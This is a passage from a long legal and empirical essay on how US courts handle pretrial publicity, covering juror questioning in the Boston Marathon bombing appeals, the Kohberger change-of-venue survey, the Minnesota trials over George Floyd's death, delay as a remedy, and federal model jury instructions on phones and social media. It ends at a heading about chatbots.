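O'Toole struck out a proposed question about the media that would have asked each person to list the facts they had learned about the case from the news and elsewhere. He thought it would produce "unmanageable data" that would take over the process. When the defence asked again during the individual interviews, he refused to put the question to everybody but let lawyers follow up on particular answers. The Death Penalty Information Center notes in its account of the appeals that nine of the twelve jurors never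 told the court what they had read or heard.

### Asking about fairness and asking about content

When a judge asks potential jurors whether they can set aside what they have heard and decide on the evidence, the jurors assess their own bias. The judge can make that assessment instead by asking what they have heard. Suppose a judge has ruled that jurors may not hear about a confession because the police obtained it illegally. Two potential jurors have read about it, and both sincerely promise to be fair, just as people who have read only the defendant's name do. The judge needs to ask what they have heard to learn that they know about the confession.

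The second question takes longer, and the time adds up with 256 people to interview. If a judge asks it in front of other potential jurors, they can learn information from one person's answer. Asking it may also fix an opinion that would otherwise have faded, as Freedman, Martin and Mota's experiment suggested.

In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the Supreme Court had considered whether judges must ask potential jurors what they have heard about a case. Dawud Majid Mu'Min, already in prison for murder, killed a woman while he was out on a work detail. Newspapers reported his earlier murder and said he had confessed to the new one. The trial judge asked potential jurors whether they had heard about the case and whether they had formed an opinion, but would not ask what they had heard. Eight of the twelve jurors knew something about it, and all twelve indicated that they could be impartial. The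 justices upheld the conviction by five votes to four, holding that the Sixth Amendment does not require questions about the content of publicity, though they agreed that such questions could help. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to believe a juror's promise to be impartial without knowing what the juror would have to set aside.

In *Mu'Min*, the justices also said that federal appeal courts could use their supervisory power, their general authority over trial courts, to set higher standards than the Constitution does. The First Circuit, the federal appeal court for Massachusetts, had done this in 1968 in *Patriarca v. United States*, as the National Constitution Center explains. Under *Patriarca*, if a lawyer in a heavily publicised case asks, the judge must find out the "kind and degree" of each potential juror's exposure.

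In July 2020 the First Circuit applied that rule and overturned Tsarnaev's death sentences. It also found that O'Toole should have let the jury hear evidence linking Tamerlan to an earlier triple murder, which the defence had wanted to use to show that he dominated his younger brother. The court left enough convictions in place to keep Tsarnaev in prison for life, whether or not he was sentenced to death again.

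Critics objected that the appeal court had treated one question as essential when prospective jurors had been asked a hundred others. McCoy (2021) argued in *Boston Bomber's Death Sentence Should Not Have Been Vacated* that the questioning had been sufficient. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* (2021) called the *Patriarca* requirement an "inflexible" rule with no legal foundation.

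The Supreme Court agreed in March 2022 and reinstated the death sentences by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that trial judges have broad discretion over what to ask, and that an appeal court may not use its supervisory power to require particular lines of questioning. Howe on the Court reports that Thomas also relied on the rest of the selection process, including the form that had asked jurors whether the news had led them to conclusions about guilt. That is a fair point in O'Toole's favour, since the form did not stop more than 900 people from telling him they thought Tsarnaev was guilty. But it could not show him what those opinions were based on, or who had formed an opinion without realising it.

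Since 2022, American judges may ask jurors what they have seen about a case, but neither the Constitution nor a federal appeals court's supervisory power requires them to.

### Two jurors' posts

The Supreme Court had ruled only on the unasked question and the excluded evidence, so Tsarnaev's remaining arguments went back to the First Circuit. One concerned two jurors whose social media posts did not match what they had told the court.

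The first, Juror 138, wrote on Facebook on January 5, 2015 that he was at the courthouse for jury duty. Friends replied that Tsarnaev had "no shot in hell" with him on the jury. Later that morning O'Toole ordered everyone in the room not to discuss the case, and mentioned Facebook by name. Early that afternoon the juror returned to the conversation and described the selection process and how close he had sat to Tsarnaev, but wrote that he could not say much more because it was "against the rules". A friend told him to "play the part" to get on the jury and send Tsarnaev to jail. Eighteen days later, when O'Toole asked whether anybody on Facebook was commenting on the trial, the juror said under oath that nobody was.

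The second, Juror 286, who became the jury's foreperson, had written on her form that she did not believe she had commented on the case online. The Death Penalty Information Center counts 22 tweets and retweets by her about the bombing. Most expressed grief or local pride, but one retweet called Tsarnaev a "piece of garbage".

The defence found the posts after the individual interviews and reported them two days after the interviews ended. The jurors had not yet been sworn in, and both were in the courthouse the morning O'Toole took up the complaint. He refused to remove them or question them again, saying the objections were late and speculative.

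In March 2024 the First Circuit held that O'Toole should have questioned the jurors about their posts. Kayatta's opinion acknowledged that friends exaggerate and joke on social media, and that many people in Boston would have shared Juror 286's feelings in 2013. Had the jurors disclosed the posts, O'Toole could reasonably have kept Juror 138 on without asking him anything more. The posts were serious because the jurors had given false answers. A person who lies to get onto a jury probably wants a particular result, while a person who misunderstood the question or forgot an old tweet may be fair. Without questioning the jurors, O'Toole could not tell which had happened.

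The appeal court therefore told O'Toole to investigate rather than ordering a new sentencing trial itself. If either juror should have been removed for bias, Tsarnaev gets a new trial on the penalty alone. A defendant must normally show that a juror was more likely than not biased. But the trial court refused Tsarnaev's request when the jurors' answers were fresh, so he also gets the new trial if faded memories now make it impossible to decide whether a juror should have been removed. His lawyers doubted that the inquiry would work, because a juror who admitted lying would be admitting perjury and undoing the verdict. Kayatta replied that judges regularly weigh explanations from people with reasons to lie.

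The inquiry has been slow. On July 31, 2025, the First Circuit refused a defence request to remove O'Toole from the case, and WBUR (2025) reported that it was unclear when he might rule on the jurors. The death sentence was still in doubt, more than ten years after a few minutes of questioning could have settled the matter.

A similar dispute has since arisen in a Massachusetts state court. In September 2026 a lawyer for Lindsay Clancy, who was on trial for murder, asked the judge to question the only juror who had wanted to convict her. The lawyer questioned whether the juror had answered truthfully on the questionnaire and before the judge, and alleged that he had used a phone during deliberations, according to PBS News' *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (2026). These are one side's allegations, but the case shows how much can depend on one juror's answers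 when a verdict must be unanimous.

### What experiments show about the questions

Juror 138 may have lied. Most jurors presumably do not, and psychologists have been more interested in whether jurors who sincerely promise to be impartial can keep that promise.

Moran and Cutler (1991), in *The Prejudicial Impact of Pretrial Publicity*, surveyed people about two real criminal cases in their own communities. Those who knew more details from the news thought the defendants more likely to be guilty, but they were no more likely to say that they could not be impartial. The survey cannot show that the news caused the belief in guilt, but it does show that people's answers about their impartiality did not track their opinions about guilt. A court that asks jurors only whether they can be fair relies on their answers to reveal such opinions.

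Judges and lawyers may not do much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases with Prejudicial Pretrial Publicity* (1991), Kerr and three colleagues recorded mock jurors answering the kind of questions lawyers ask about publicity. Judges and lawyers watched the recordings and decided whom they would remove. The mock jurors they would have kept were about as likely to convict as those they would have removed. This is the more worrying result for courts, because *Skilling* and *Mu'Min* both rely on the trial judge's ability to assess jurors in person.

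Longer questioning has a mixed record. *A Test of Voir Dire as a Remedy for the Prejudicial Effects of Pretrial Publicity* (Dexter, Cutler and Moran, 1992) describes a small experiment in which some students read hostile articles about a murder defendant and others did not. Before watching the trial on video, the students underwent either minimal questioning or an extended version that also taught them about the need to set publicity aside. Extended questioning made students less inclined to think the defendant guilty whether or not they had read the articles, so the gap between readers and non-readers remained. The longer session may have taught the presumption of innocence more than it countered the publicity.

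Questions can also help the judge identify and remove biased people, which Dexter and her colleagues did not test. *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno and colleagues, 2021) did, using mock jurors in civil cases. Answers to specific questions about attitudes and experiences helped to predict verdicts, while answers to a few general questions about fairness predicted them much less well. Because the cases were civil and the questions were about attitudes rather than news coverage, the finding supports O'Toole's long form more directly than it supports the question he struck out.

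Salerno and her colleagues also tested what lawyers call rehabilitation. When a potential juror admits a bias, the judge often explains the juror's duty and asks whether the person could still follow the law. If the person says yes, they can stay. After rehabilitation, the mock jurors' existing views still influenced their verdicts.

In *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, Crocker and Kovera (2010) studied mock jurors, some of them biased against the insanity defence and some not. The jurors answered either standard questions or rehabilitative ones from a judge, then watched a trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. Rehabilitation lowered ratings of guilt by a similar amount in both groups, so it did not bring the biased jurors into line with the others. When a juror says "yes, I can be fair" after such questioning, the judge learns mostly that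 the juror knows which answer is wanted.

A hypothetical example shows how much screening could achieve. Suppose that publicity has tilted 30 of 100 potential jurors towards conviction. If the judge asks whether they can be fair, and 6 of the 30 admit that they cannot and are dismissed, 24 of the remaining 94 are tilted, and a random jury of twelve will contain about three of them on average. If the judge instead asks what they have seen, and so identifies and dismisses 18 of the 30, 12 of the remaining 82 are tilted, and the jury will contain slightly fewer than two on average. Under either method, most juries would still include at least one tilted member.

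### Researching jurors' accounts

The defence found out about Jurors 138 and 286 by looking them up. Lawyers in large cases now often do this, sometimes hiring consultants to search for each name on the list and read whatever is public. They use what they find to write questions for that person, to ask the judge to remove them, or to decide where to use a peremptory strike.

The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to communicate privately with jurors or potential jurors, and in 2014 its ethics committee applied this to the internet in Formal Opinion 466. A lawyer may read a juror's public posts but may not send a friend request, personally or through somebody else, to see private ones. If a platform automatically tells jurors who has viewed their profiles, the committee did not count the notice as contact by the lawyer, because the platform sends it. The New York City Bar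 Association had been stricter in 2012, warning that such a notice might be a forbidden communication. Lawyers who discover that a juror has committed fraud or a crime connected with the case must take steps to correct it and, if necessary, tell the judge.

Some commentators call checking jurors' online accounts "internet frisking", and jurors who never asked to take part in a trial have some reason to resent it. The Boston case shows that courts nevertheless benefit from these checks, but the First Circuit did not require them. Kayatta wrote that, with hundreds of candidates, lawyers could reasonably rely on a juror's statement that they had not commented online, and did not need to check every account before the interviews.

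This kind of research finds only people who post. O'Toole understood from Juror 138's form that he posted once or twice a week but looked at Facebook every day, and the juror explained that he played on his phone in the passenger seat of a city truck. A search of his profile could find what he wrote but not what he scrolled past, and someone who watched a hundred videos about a defendant without liking, sharing or commenting on any of them would leave no public record of it.

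### Whether anyone can describe a year of their feed

The Boston form had questions about the source, amount and timing of the news people had followed. In 2015 many could name a newspaper or television station as their source. Recommender systems have made such questions much harder to answer. Someone who watches 100 short videos a day sees 36,500 in a year. If one in 200 is about a particular case, that person has seen about 180 clips about it, from accounts whose names they may never have noticed.

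People are poor at estimating even how much time they spend online. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 comparisons of people's reported digital media use with the use logged by their devices or accounts. The correlation was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Remembering which clips one saw, and when, is surely harder than estimating hours.

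Courts could ask prospective jurors for their viewing histories, which TikTok and YouTube let users see or download. These would be far more reliable than memory, but they would also reveal a great deal about a person's health, politics and private life that has nothing to do with the trial, and people who objected would have a good reason to avoid jury service. A judge might reasonably ask for a viewing history in a rare case, for example to test an allegation like the one against Juror 138, but it would be hard to justify asking 1,373 people for theirs.

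The question O'Toole refused would have asked people to list the facts they had learned. This avoids most of the difficulty, because a person can say what they believe about a case without remembering which clip it came from. "He confessed" is equally useful to a judge whether the juror got it from the *Boston Globe*, a stranger's video or a deepfake. If the answer is false, the judge also learns that a fabrication has reached the jury pool, which nobody in the Combs trial could establish about the invented witnesses. Feeds therefore strengthen the case for asking jurors what they have learned and weaken the case for asking about their media habits.

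Asking jurors what they have seen would not catch everything, because someone may still dislike a defendant without remembering any fact behind the dislike. A question about feelings, such as "What is your impression of him?", would be a sensible addition. O'Toole's complaint about unmanageable data is also weaker now that software could sort 1,373 written answers in minutes, though the lawyers would still have to read the ones that mattered.

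### Whether screening removes the young

Gabryella Carrelli, a law student at the University of Chicago, sees a drawback in asking jurors about social media at all. In *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22* she argues that the accused's right to an impartial jury may conflict with the right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community, which the Supreme Court has read into the Sixth Amendment. Adults under 30 are about twice as likely as those over 65 to get news of local crime from social media, so if lawyers remove people who have seen posts about a case, the jury will get older.

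Carrelli's figures for TikTok can be used to estimate roughly how large the effect is. In the United States, 59% of adults under 30 use TikTok, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 26% of those aged 50 to 64, and 10% of those 65 and older. The estimate assumes a hypothetical pool with 100 people from each group.

| Age group | In the pool | Left if the judge removes every TikTok user | Left if the judge removes one TikTok user in four |
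|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 100 | 41 | 85 |
| 30 to 49 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 50 to 64 | 100 | 74 | 94 |
| Older | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Share under 30 | 25% | 15% | 23% |

Removing every user would cut the young people's share by about two-fifths, but no judge does that, and under *Irvin*, merely having heard of a case is not enough for a challenge for cause. If the judge removes only people who have formed a fixed opinion, the loss is likely to be nearer the figure in the last column. Carrelli's worry is strongest where nearly every young person has seen the posts and lawyers use their peremptory strikes on anyone who has, as might happen in Mangione's trial.

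Under *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), a defendant who claims that a jury was not drawn from a fair cross-section of the community must show that the underrepresented group is distinctive, that its share of the panels from which juries are picked is not fair and reasonable compared with its share of the community, and that the way the court assembles those panels systematically leaves its members out. The state can still win by showing that the practice serves an important interest. In *Duren*, Missouri let women opt out of jury service by asking. Women were more than half of the adults in the county but only about 15% of the people on its jury panels.

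Courts have generally refused to treat the young as a distinctive group, because everyone passes through youth. Carrelli replies that people born around 2000 grew up with the internet and will keep the outlook it gave them for life. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about ageing, but generations have no clear boundaries. Forty-one per cent of adults under 30 do not use TikTok and 40% of those aged 30 to 49 do, so use of the app varies within each generation as well as between them.

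To show underrepresentation, Carrelli points to the number of young people whom questioning might remove. But *Duren* applies to the panel that arrives at the courthouse, before voir dire. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986) the Supreme Court declined to extend the cross-section rule to the twelve people who finally sit, and in *Holland v. Illinois* (1990) it held that the rule does not restrict peremptory strikes. As the law stands, this probably defeats the claim by itself. If the 1,373 people in Boston had been a perfect sample of eastern Massachusetts, O'Toole would not have breached *Duren* by removing any of them later.

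Carrelli argues that the exclusion is systematic, even if nobody intends it, because it results from routine screening and the way feeds distribute posts. She is right that an accidental pattern can count, since *Duren* does not require intent. But Missouri's exemption applied to women because they were women, while a judge who removes a juror for bias has made a finding about one person. The state would also have an unusually good justification, since the removal is meant to give the defendant the impartial jury that the same amendment guarantees.

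Carrelli's claim would therefore very likely fail in court, though losing young jurors because of their phones would still be a problem. The Supreme Court has barred lawyers from striking potential jurors for their race or sex, but not for their age, so a lawyer who thinks young people will sympathise with Mangione can strike them without mentioning TikTok. Judges can reduce the damage by removing people for beliefs they refuse to reconsider rather than for posts they have seen, which again requires asking them what they believe. In the trials of social media companies, where most potential jurors use the defendant's product, removing everyone who had been exposed would leave hardly anyone to serve.

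## The Idaho student murders: moving or delaying a trial

Questioning potential jurors removes biased people one at a time. If a judge thinks most of a community shares a bias, the court can move the trial or delay it until feelings cool. Bryan Kohberger's lawyers asked an Idaho judge to move his trial, and the two sides left an unusually full record of the evidence for and against the move.

On November 13, 2022, someone stabbed four University of Idaho students to death in a house near the campus in Moscow. On December 30, police arrested Bryan Kohberger, a graduate student at a university across the state line. Moscow is in Latah County, which has about 41,000 residents, of whom about 25,000 could serve on a jury. A magistrate judge issued a gag order within days of the arrest, and the trial judge, John Judge, later banned media cameras from the courtroom. Neither order applied to people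 posting about the case online. Even before the arrest, police were using a "rumor control" section in their press releases to correct false claims, such as that the victims had been tied up and gagged.

### How a venue survey works

The defence can commission a poll to show, before jurors are summoned, that a community is prejudiced. Kohberger's lawyers hired Bryan Edelman, a social psychologist and trial consultant. Between March and July 2024, callers dialled random numbers and interviewed 400 potential jurors in Latah County, 400 in Ada County (which contains Boise), 200 in Canyon County and 202 in Bannock County.

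The callers began with general questions about criminal justice, then described the case and asked whether the person had heard of it. They asked only people who had heard of it about Kohberger's guilt, how closely they followed the news and which claims they had heard. The callers did not reveal who was paying for the survey. Veronica Dahir, a survey researcher, explained in a declaration filed with the defence's *Reply to State's Objection to Defendant's Motion for Change of Venue* (2024) that people who did not want to help Kohberger might otherwise refuse to answer, or pretend to know nothing.

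The first two columns of figures below come from Latah County District Court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Change Venue* (2024). Multiplying them gives the third, the share of all respondents who thought Kohberger guilty.

| County | Recognised the case | Of those, thought him guilty | Thought him guilty, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latah | 98% | 67% | 66% |
| Ada | 93% | 68% | 63% |
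| Canyon | 90% | 69% | 62% |
| Bannock | 84% | 76% | 64% |

The gap between Latah County's 66% and Ada County's 63% could be due to chance alone. A random sample of 400 can be off by about five percentage points in either direction, and the difference between two such samples by nearly seven.

The third column gives a better comparison than the second, which can mislead. Kohberger's lawyers also gave the court survey results from other cases, including that of Andrew Delke, a Nashville police officer charged with murder. In Nashville's own county, 67% of people recognised the case, compared with 16% in Hamilton County, elsewhere in Tennessee. Among those who recognised it, 48% in Nashville and 53% in Hamilton County thought Delke guilty, which on its own would favour staying in Nashville. If the callers asked only those people about guilt, as they did in Idaho, about 32% of everyone in Nashville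 thought him guilty, compared with about 8% in Hamilton County. Measured by the share of everyone who thought the defendant guilty, a move would have made a large difference to Delke but almost none to Kohberger.

Other answers gave Kohberger stronger evidence. In Latah County, 39% of respondents said they had felt more stress, anxiety or fear while the killer was at large, compared with 17% in Ada County, a gap far too large to be chance. Latah residents were also about twice as likely to follow the case very closely (29% against 15%), and more likely to have ties to the university or to the police who investigated. Edelman testified that these connections and experiences, rather than the presumption of guilt, were the real obstacle to an impartial jury.

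The callers also asked how the community would react to an acquittal. "They'd burn the courthouse down," said one person in Latah County. "They would go on with life as always," said one in Ada County. The defence picked these quotations, which do not show how common either view was.

Kohberger's lawyers overstated one survey result. Their *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Change Venue* (2024) claimed that 51% of the Latah residents who thought him guilty had an opinion that nothing would change. Those respondents had agreed only that he would have a difficult time convincing them he was not guilty. The share who agreed was higher in each of the other three counties, at 53% to 57%.

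### The media count and the state's answer

The defence's second kind of evidence was a count of news stories, compiled by the media monitoring company Truescope. Latah County had 36% of Idaho's newspaper and television coverage of the case but less than 3% of the state's population. Ada County had 34% of the coverage and a much larger population, so Truescope's president, Todd Murphy, described the coverage there as more diluted. He estimated that each person in Latah had twice the chance of seeing a story. The idea of dilution is questionable, because a viewer in Boise sees the same television report however many neighbours are watching. People in both counties had access to a similar amount of local coverage.

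The count also left out YouTube, podcasts, streaming services and private Facebook groups, because nobody could tell which county their audiences lived in. Both sides agreed that this material was often the most inflammatory. The comparison between counties therefore covered only older media.

In the *State's Objection to Defendant's Motion to Change Venue* (2024), the Latah County Prosecutor's Office argued that the legal test is partiality rather than knowledge. It also argued that, by the defence's own figures, people in Latah County were the least likely to think Kohberger guilty among those who knew of the case. Prosecutors proposed to summon 1,800 people, have them fill in questionnaires and interview the remaining candidates privately. Only one in a hundred would have to qualify to produce twelve jurors and six alternates. They also objected that Edelman had never asked people whether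 they could set their opinions aside, though Moran and Cutler's surveys suggest that the answers would have been of little use.

The prosecutors had a stronger objection, that people with views about a trial may be more willing to talk about it. In Latah County, 1,417 people refused to take part and 400 completed the interview. Dahir replied that if only people who knew about the case had taken part, recognition would have been the same in every county, but it ranged from 84% to 98%. She also cited a review of 30 studies in which the refusal rate explained only about 11% of the variation in bias. Even if the poll did exaggerate knowledge of the case, it probably did so in all four counties, which matters less for comparing them.

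The survey itself may have prejudiced potential jurors. Two of its questions repeated rumours that Kohberger had stalked one of the victims and followed one on social media. Prosecutors said the stalking story was untrue and calculated that about 220 people in Latah County first heard it from the defence's pollster. The judge stopped the calls in March 2024 but let them resume in April. He explained in the *Order Allowing Defense Surveys to Continue* (2024) that lawyers had by then read the questions aloud in open court, so stopping the calls would no longer protect the jury pool. The damage was probably slight, since 220 people are less than 1% of the county's potential jurors.

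### Why the judge moved the trial

In September 2024 the judge granted the motion. He presumed prejudice under a rule that requires only a "reasonable likelihood" that publicity will prevent a fair trial. He called this a "rather low standard", and it is lower than the standard in *Skilling*, which requires an extreme case. He declined to find actual prejudice because the survey's respondents were anonymous and had not answered questions in court.

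The judge gave weight to the fear people had felt, the size of the county and the tone of the coverage. The coverage included 1,222 pages from one local newspaper and a headline calling Kohberger the "UI killer". He reasoned that if half of the county's roughly 24,000 potential jurors had fixed opinions, 12,000 would remain, and many of those could not spare three months. On the same assumption, Ada County would still have more than 200,000.

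This arithmetic is less persuasive than it looks, because the judge expected to have only about 1,800 people fill in the long questionnaire. If half of them had fixed opinions, 900 would be left in either county, and the court needed 18. The court would not have questioned Ada County's other open-minded residents. A small population matters more because its members are more likely to know a witness, an investigator or one another, which the judge also gave as a reason.

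He added that he would have moved the trial even without any prejudice, because the county lacked the staff and facilities to hold it. The sheriff had too few deputies, and only one clerk knew how to process potential jurors. The jury room was crowded with twelve people in it, and its door was not soundproof. The state had also called no witnesses to challenge the defence's experts. The decision is therefore weaker support for moving other trials than its result suggests.

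Six days later, the Idaho Supreme Court's *Order for Change of Venue* (2024) moved the case to Ada County. Kohberger pleaded guilty in 2025, before a jury was seated, so nobody can say whether jurors in Boise would have judged him more fairly.

Judges had already moved two other Idaho murder trials, those of Lori Vallow and Chad Daybell, to Ada County. Kohberger's lawyers cited interviews in which jurors from both trials praised the courthouse and its staff, who brought them in by bus underneath the building and kept them away from the press. The interviews are useful evidence about protecting jurors during a trial, but they do not show that the jurors arrived with fewer opinions. Comparing verdicts in moved and unmoved trials would not show this either, because judges tend to move the most notorious cases. A fairer test would be to give the same questionnaire to people summoned in both counties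 before the judge decides whether to move the trial.

### Why Minnesota kept the Floyd trials in Minneapolis

The test in Minnesota is also whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" that a fair trial is impossible, but Judge Peter Cahill twice refused to move Derek Chauvin's trial out of Hennepin County, which contains Minneapolis. He refused the second time in March 2021, after the city had agreed, during jury selection, to pay George Floyd's family $27 million. Cahill doubted that any part of the state had escaped the news. In MinnPost's *Derek Chauvin's attorneys are asking to move his trial* (2021), Mary Moriarty, a former chief public defender, said he reasoned that jurors elsewhere would know the same things as jurors in Minneapolis.

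Cahill relied on jury selection instead, which he described in Hennepin County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Opinion Continuing Trial* (2022), a ruling about two of the other officers. Of the first 131 people on Chauvin's panel, the two sides agreed to drop 33 after reading their questionnaires, and Cahill removed 39 more for cause after interviews. The defence left four of its 18 peremptory strikes unused, which Minnesota courts may treat as a sign that it was satisfied with the jury. In 2023, the appeal judges found that Chauvin had not shown that publicity had prejudiced the jurors, Law & Crime reported.

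The officers in the later case, Tou Thao and J. Alexander Kueng, also asked to move their trial. Cahill searched newspaper archives and found heavy coverage all over Minnesota. He wrote that the defence had given him no firm basis for thinking any other county was substantially less affected.

Such a basis may have existed. One of the surveys that Kohberger's lawyers cited came from the case against Kueng and his fellow officers. Nearly everyone in all three counties surveyed recognised the case, as Cahill supposed. But 60% of those in Hennepin County thought the defendants guilty, compared with 47% in neighbouring Dakota County and 49% in Olmsted County, further south. Kohberger's lawyers did not state how many people had answered. If 400 people answered in each county, these gaps of 13 and 11 points would be too large to put down to chance. Both are much larger than any gap between Latah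 and Ada on the same question.

Judging by belief in guilt, Cahill may therefore have had the stronger case for moving a trial, although he refused to do so. His count of articles showed that people everywhere had heard about Floyd's death, but not whether they had drawn the same conclusion. His order does not mention the survey.

### Courts that left social media out

The Idaho judge took social media into account, describing the false theories circulating on Facebook, podcasts and blogs as "perhaps more challenging" than the news coverage. Earlier courts had often refused to consider such material. Tenzer collected their decisions and argues that the refusals violate the Sixth Amendment.

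In *Dering v. State* (2015), relatives of a victim in a small Texas community set up a Facebook memorial page that blamed the defendant. The appeal court would not count the page as evidence, because one hostile person could have posted under several names and readers could not tell whether a profile was real. In a Pennsylvania murder case the same year, 98 of 101 potential jurors had heard about the defendant's involvement, much of it from social media. The appeal court did not consider the posts but said they would not have been enough anyway. In the Boston bombing case, the defence asked to move the trial to Washington, D.C., and the court said that friending someone or liking a post does not amount to bias. In June 2018, an Indiana judge refused to bring in outside jurors for a mother charged with neglect, despite a hostile Facebook page. She changed her mind that autumn after a single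 newspaper article about the case.

Tenzer traces these refusals to three assumptions: that social media is too new to understand, that it is not a legitimate source of news, and that it consists of opinion. The last is an odd reason to ignore it, since the headlines in *Sheppard* were also full of opinion. The Texas court's objection is stronger, because posts are poor evidence of how many local people are angry, especially now that software can write them. But this is a reason to measure people's beliefs directly, as a venue survey does.

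Counting social media may not help the defendants Tenzer has in mind. A memorial page read mainly in one small county is a reason to move the trial, but a video that a platform recommends to people across the country counts against every county the trial could move to, and the more weight a judge gives it, the less reason there is to move the trial at all. Prosecutors in Idaho made this argument when they asked why the court should send a case to another county with nearly as much coverage.

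### Which kinds of prejudice stay local

Most of what set Latah County apart in the survey was residents' experiences and local ties, rather than information such as accusations, which feeds can also carry to Boise. People there had locked their doors at night while a murderer was at large. The University of Idaho was the largest employer in Moscow, with more than 4,500 employees. Its president had published a book about handling the crisis, with a chapter called "When Evil Visits Your Campus", and the police chief had said publicly that he had no doubt officers had arrested the right man. Residents were likely to know and trust both the president and the chief.

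Jurors also have to live in the community after the trial. Scott Sundby, a law professor who has interviewed many jurors from capital trials, warned that some in Moscow would fear ostracism if they did not vote for death. He cited an Arkansas juror who admitted years later that he had voted to execute Bobby Ray Fretwell only because he feared how his town would treat him. The governor spared Fretwell's life. Prosecutors objected that one juror in a trial from the 1980s proves little, and that questioning would exclude people with close ties to the case. Questioning can do that, but it is less likely to help with fear of ostracism, because nearly anyone in a small town could face it.

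Chauvin's lawyer, William Mohrman, made a similar argument about a much bigger place. He told the appeal judges that the jurors had a personal interest in the verdict because the riots had happened where they lived, according to the Star Tribune's *Derek Chauvin's attorney asks the Minnesota Court of Appeals*. He thought jurors in another county would face no risk of riots where they lived. If a juror convicts to keep the peace on their own street, a newspaper search would not reveal that influence. Economic harm can be local too, as it was in Houston after Enron's collapse, when potential jurors or their relatives might have lost jobs and savings.

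Moving a trial 300 miles is expensive, and most of the victims' close relatives lived nearer to Moscow than to Boise. The prosecutors suggested bringing jurors to Moscow from Nez Perce County, about 30 miles away, as Idaho law allows. Those jurors would have gone home each night to towns outside Moscow. The defence replied that people in Nez Perce County watched the same television stations and felt the same pressure to convict. Neither side had surveyed the county's residents, so this option, though the cheapest, had the least evidence behind it.

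### What waiting achieves

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's 1990 experiment is still a useful guide to whether delaying a trial reduces bias from publicity. Some volunteers saw factual publicity, which contained incriminating information about the defendant. Others saw emotional publicity, which contained nothing incriminating but was likely to arouse anger or distress. A delay of several days before the trial removed the bias from the factual publicity but not the bias from the emotional publicity, possibly because people forget a detail but keep the feeling that came with it.

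Cahill's two decisions on delay fit this distinction fairly well. When Chauvin's lawyer asked to postpone his trial after the settlement, Cahill refused, saying that the publicity would "continue no matter how long we continue it", according to JURIST's *Minnesota judge denies motions for continuance and change of venue* (2021). The footage of Floyd's death was extremely emotional publicity. In June 2022, Cahill postponed the trial of Thao and Kueng by seven months. A federal jury had recently convicted both men on largely the same evidence, and a third officer, Thomas Lane, had just pleaded guilty in the state case. Jurors with those specific facts fresh in mind would find it hard to presume either man innocent.

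The timing also exposed a weakness in questionnaires. The panel had filled them in before either event, so the answers were out of date, and Cahill ordered new questionnaires for a new panel. The delay's effect on jurors was never tested, because Kueng pleaded guilty and Thao let the judge decide his case.

Delay also gives publicity more time to accumulate. Local coverage of Kohberger had declined since February 2023 but rose again around each hearing and ruling, and the Idaho judge expected it to surge before the trial. Television shows, documentaries and at least one book had also come out during the two years of waiting. For a defendant in custody, delay means more time in jail before trial.

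The 1990 result depends on forgetting, and volunteers in a laboratory do not normally come across the case again before the trial. People with phones do, because a feed can bring back an old clip and a new court date gives users a reason to repost it. If a reminder the week before trial makes jurors remember what they had forgotten over a year, postponing the trial does not protect against factual publicity either. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a longer gap and showing half of the volunteers the same publicity again the day before the trial.

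## The standard instruction against phones, social media and chatbots

Wherever a trial is held, most jurors go home at the end of the day and pick up their phones. As the usual precaution, the judge instructs jurors not to look the case up or talk about it, and repeats the warning during the trial. The instruction takes almost no effort, and judges give it even in ordinary trials that nobody would consider moving or delaying.

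The instruction tells jurors not to seek or share information about the case and to disregard anything they already know about it. Jurors can choose to follow the first demand, but the second is much harder to follow, and the evidence on the two is very different.

### The federal model instruction

US federal judges can write their own instruction, but a committee of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, offers a model. The committee endorsed the first version in December 2009, after jurors' use of phones and computers had led to mistrials, dismissed jurors and fines, according to the legal blog CourtEx (2010). It revised the model in June 2012 and June 2020. The current version, the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), has the judge speak to jurors about electronic technology at five points.

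| Stage | What the judge tells or asks jurors |
|---|---|
| Jury selection | Do not discuss or research the case, and ignore anything about it that you come across online. The judge may ask whether anyone cannot comply. |
| Before the evidence | The same rules with reasons and examples, and a warning about pop-ups, targeted advertising and fake accounts |
| End of each day | A short reminder |
| Start of each day | Have you learned or shared anything about the case outside court, even by accident? |
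| Before deliberations | Discuss the case only with the other jurors, and still look nothing up. |

The ban on research covers the people, legal issues and subject matter of the case, and applies to dictionaries as well as websites. The ban on communication includes posts addressed to nobody in particular, because a witness who has yet to testify might read them. Jurors must tell the judge if they learn something by accident or find that another juror has done so.

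The committee also changed the model's title. The title in the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2012) referred to using technology to "conduct research on" a case, while the 2020 title refers to using it to "learn" about one. Jurors can learn about a case without researching it, so the 2020 text also covers information they see by accident in their feeds and possible attempts by foreign governments to manipulate them.

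The daily question is a good idea, but the model lets judges ask for a show of hands in open court. Jurors who don't want to raise a hand in front of everyone may speak privately to court staff at the next break, but they have to take that step themselves. The model also lets judges ask each juror individually, which takes longer but is probably more likely to get an honest answer because every juror has to respond.

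Appeal courts have drawn on the model for their own standard instructions. The Third Circuit's *Instructions For Use During Trial*, written for federal judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, includes the committee's recommendation in the warning that judges give before a break. The rules can still come late in a judge's instructions. In an April 2026 criminal trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota's *Preliminary Instructions to the Jury* (2026) put juror conduct eleventh of twelve topics, after the elements of the offences, reasonable doubt and note-taking.

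### Whether to name ChatGPT

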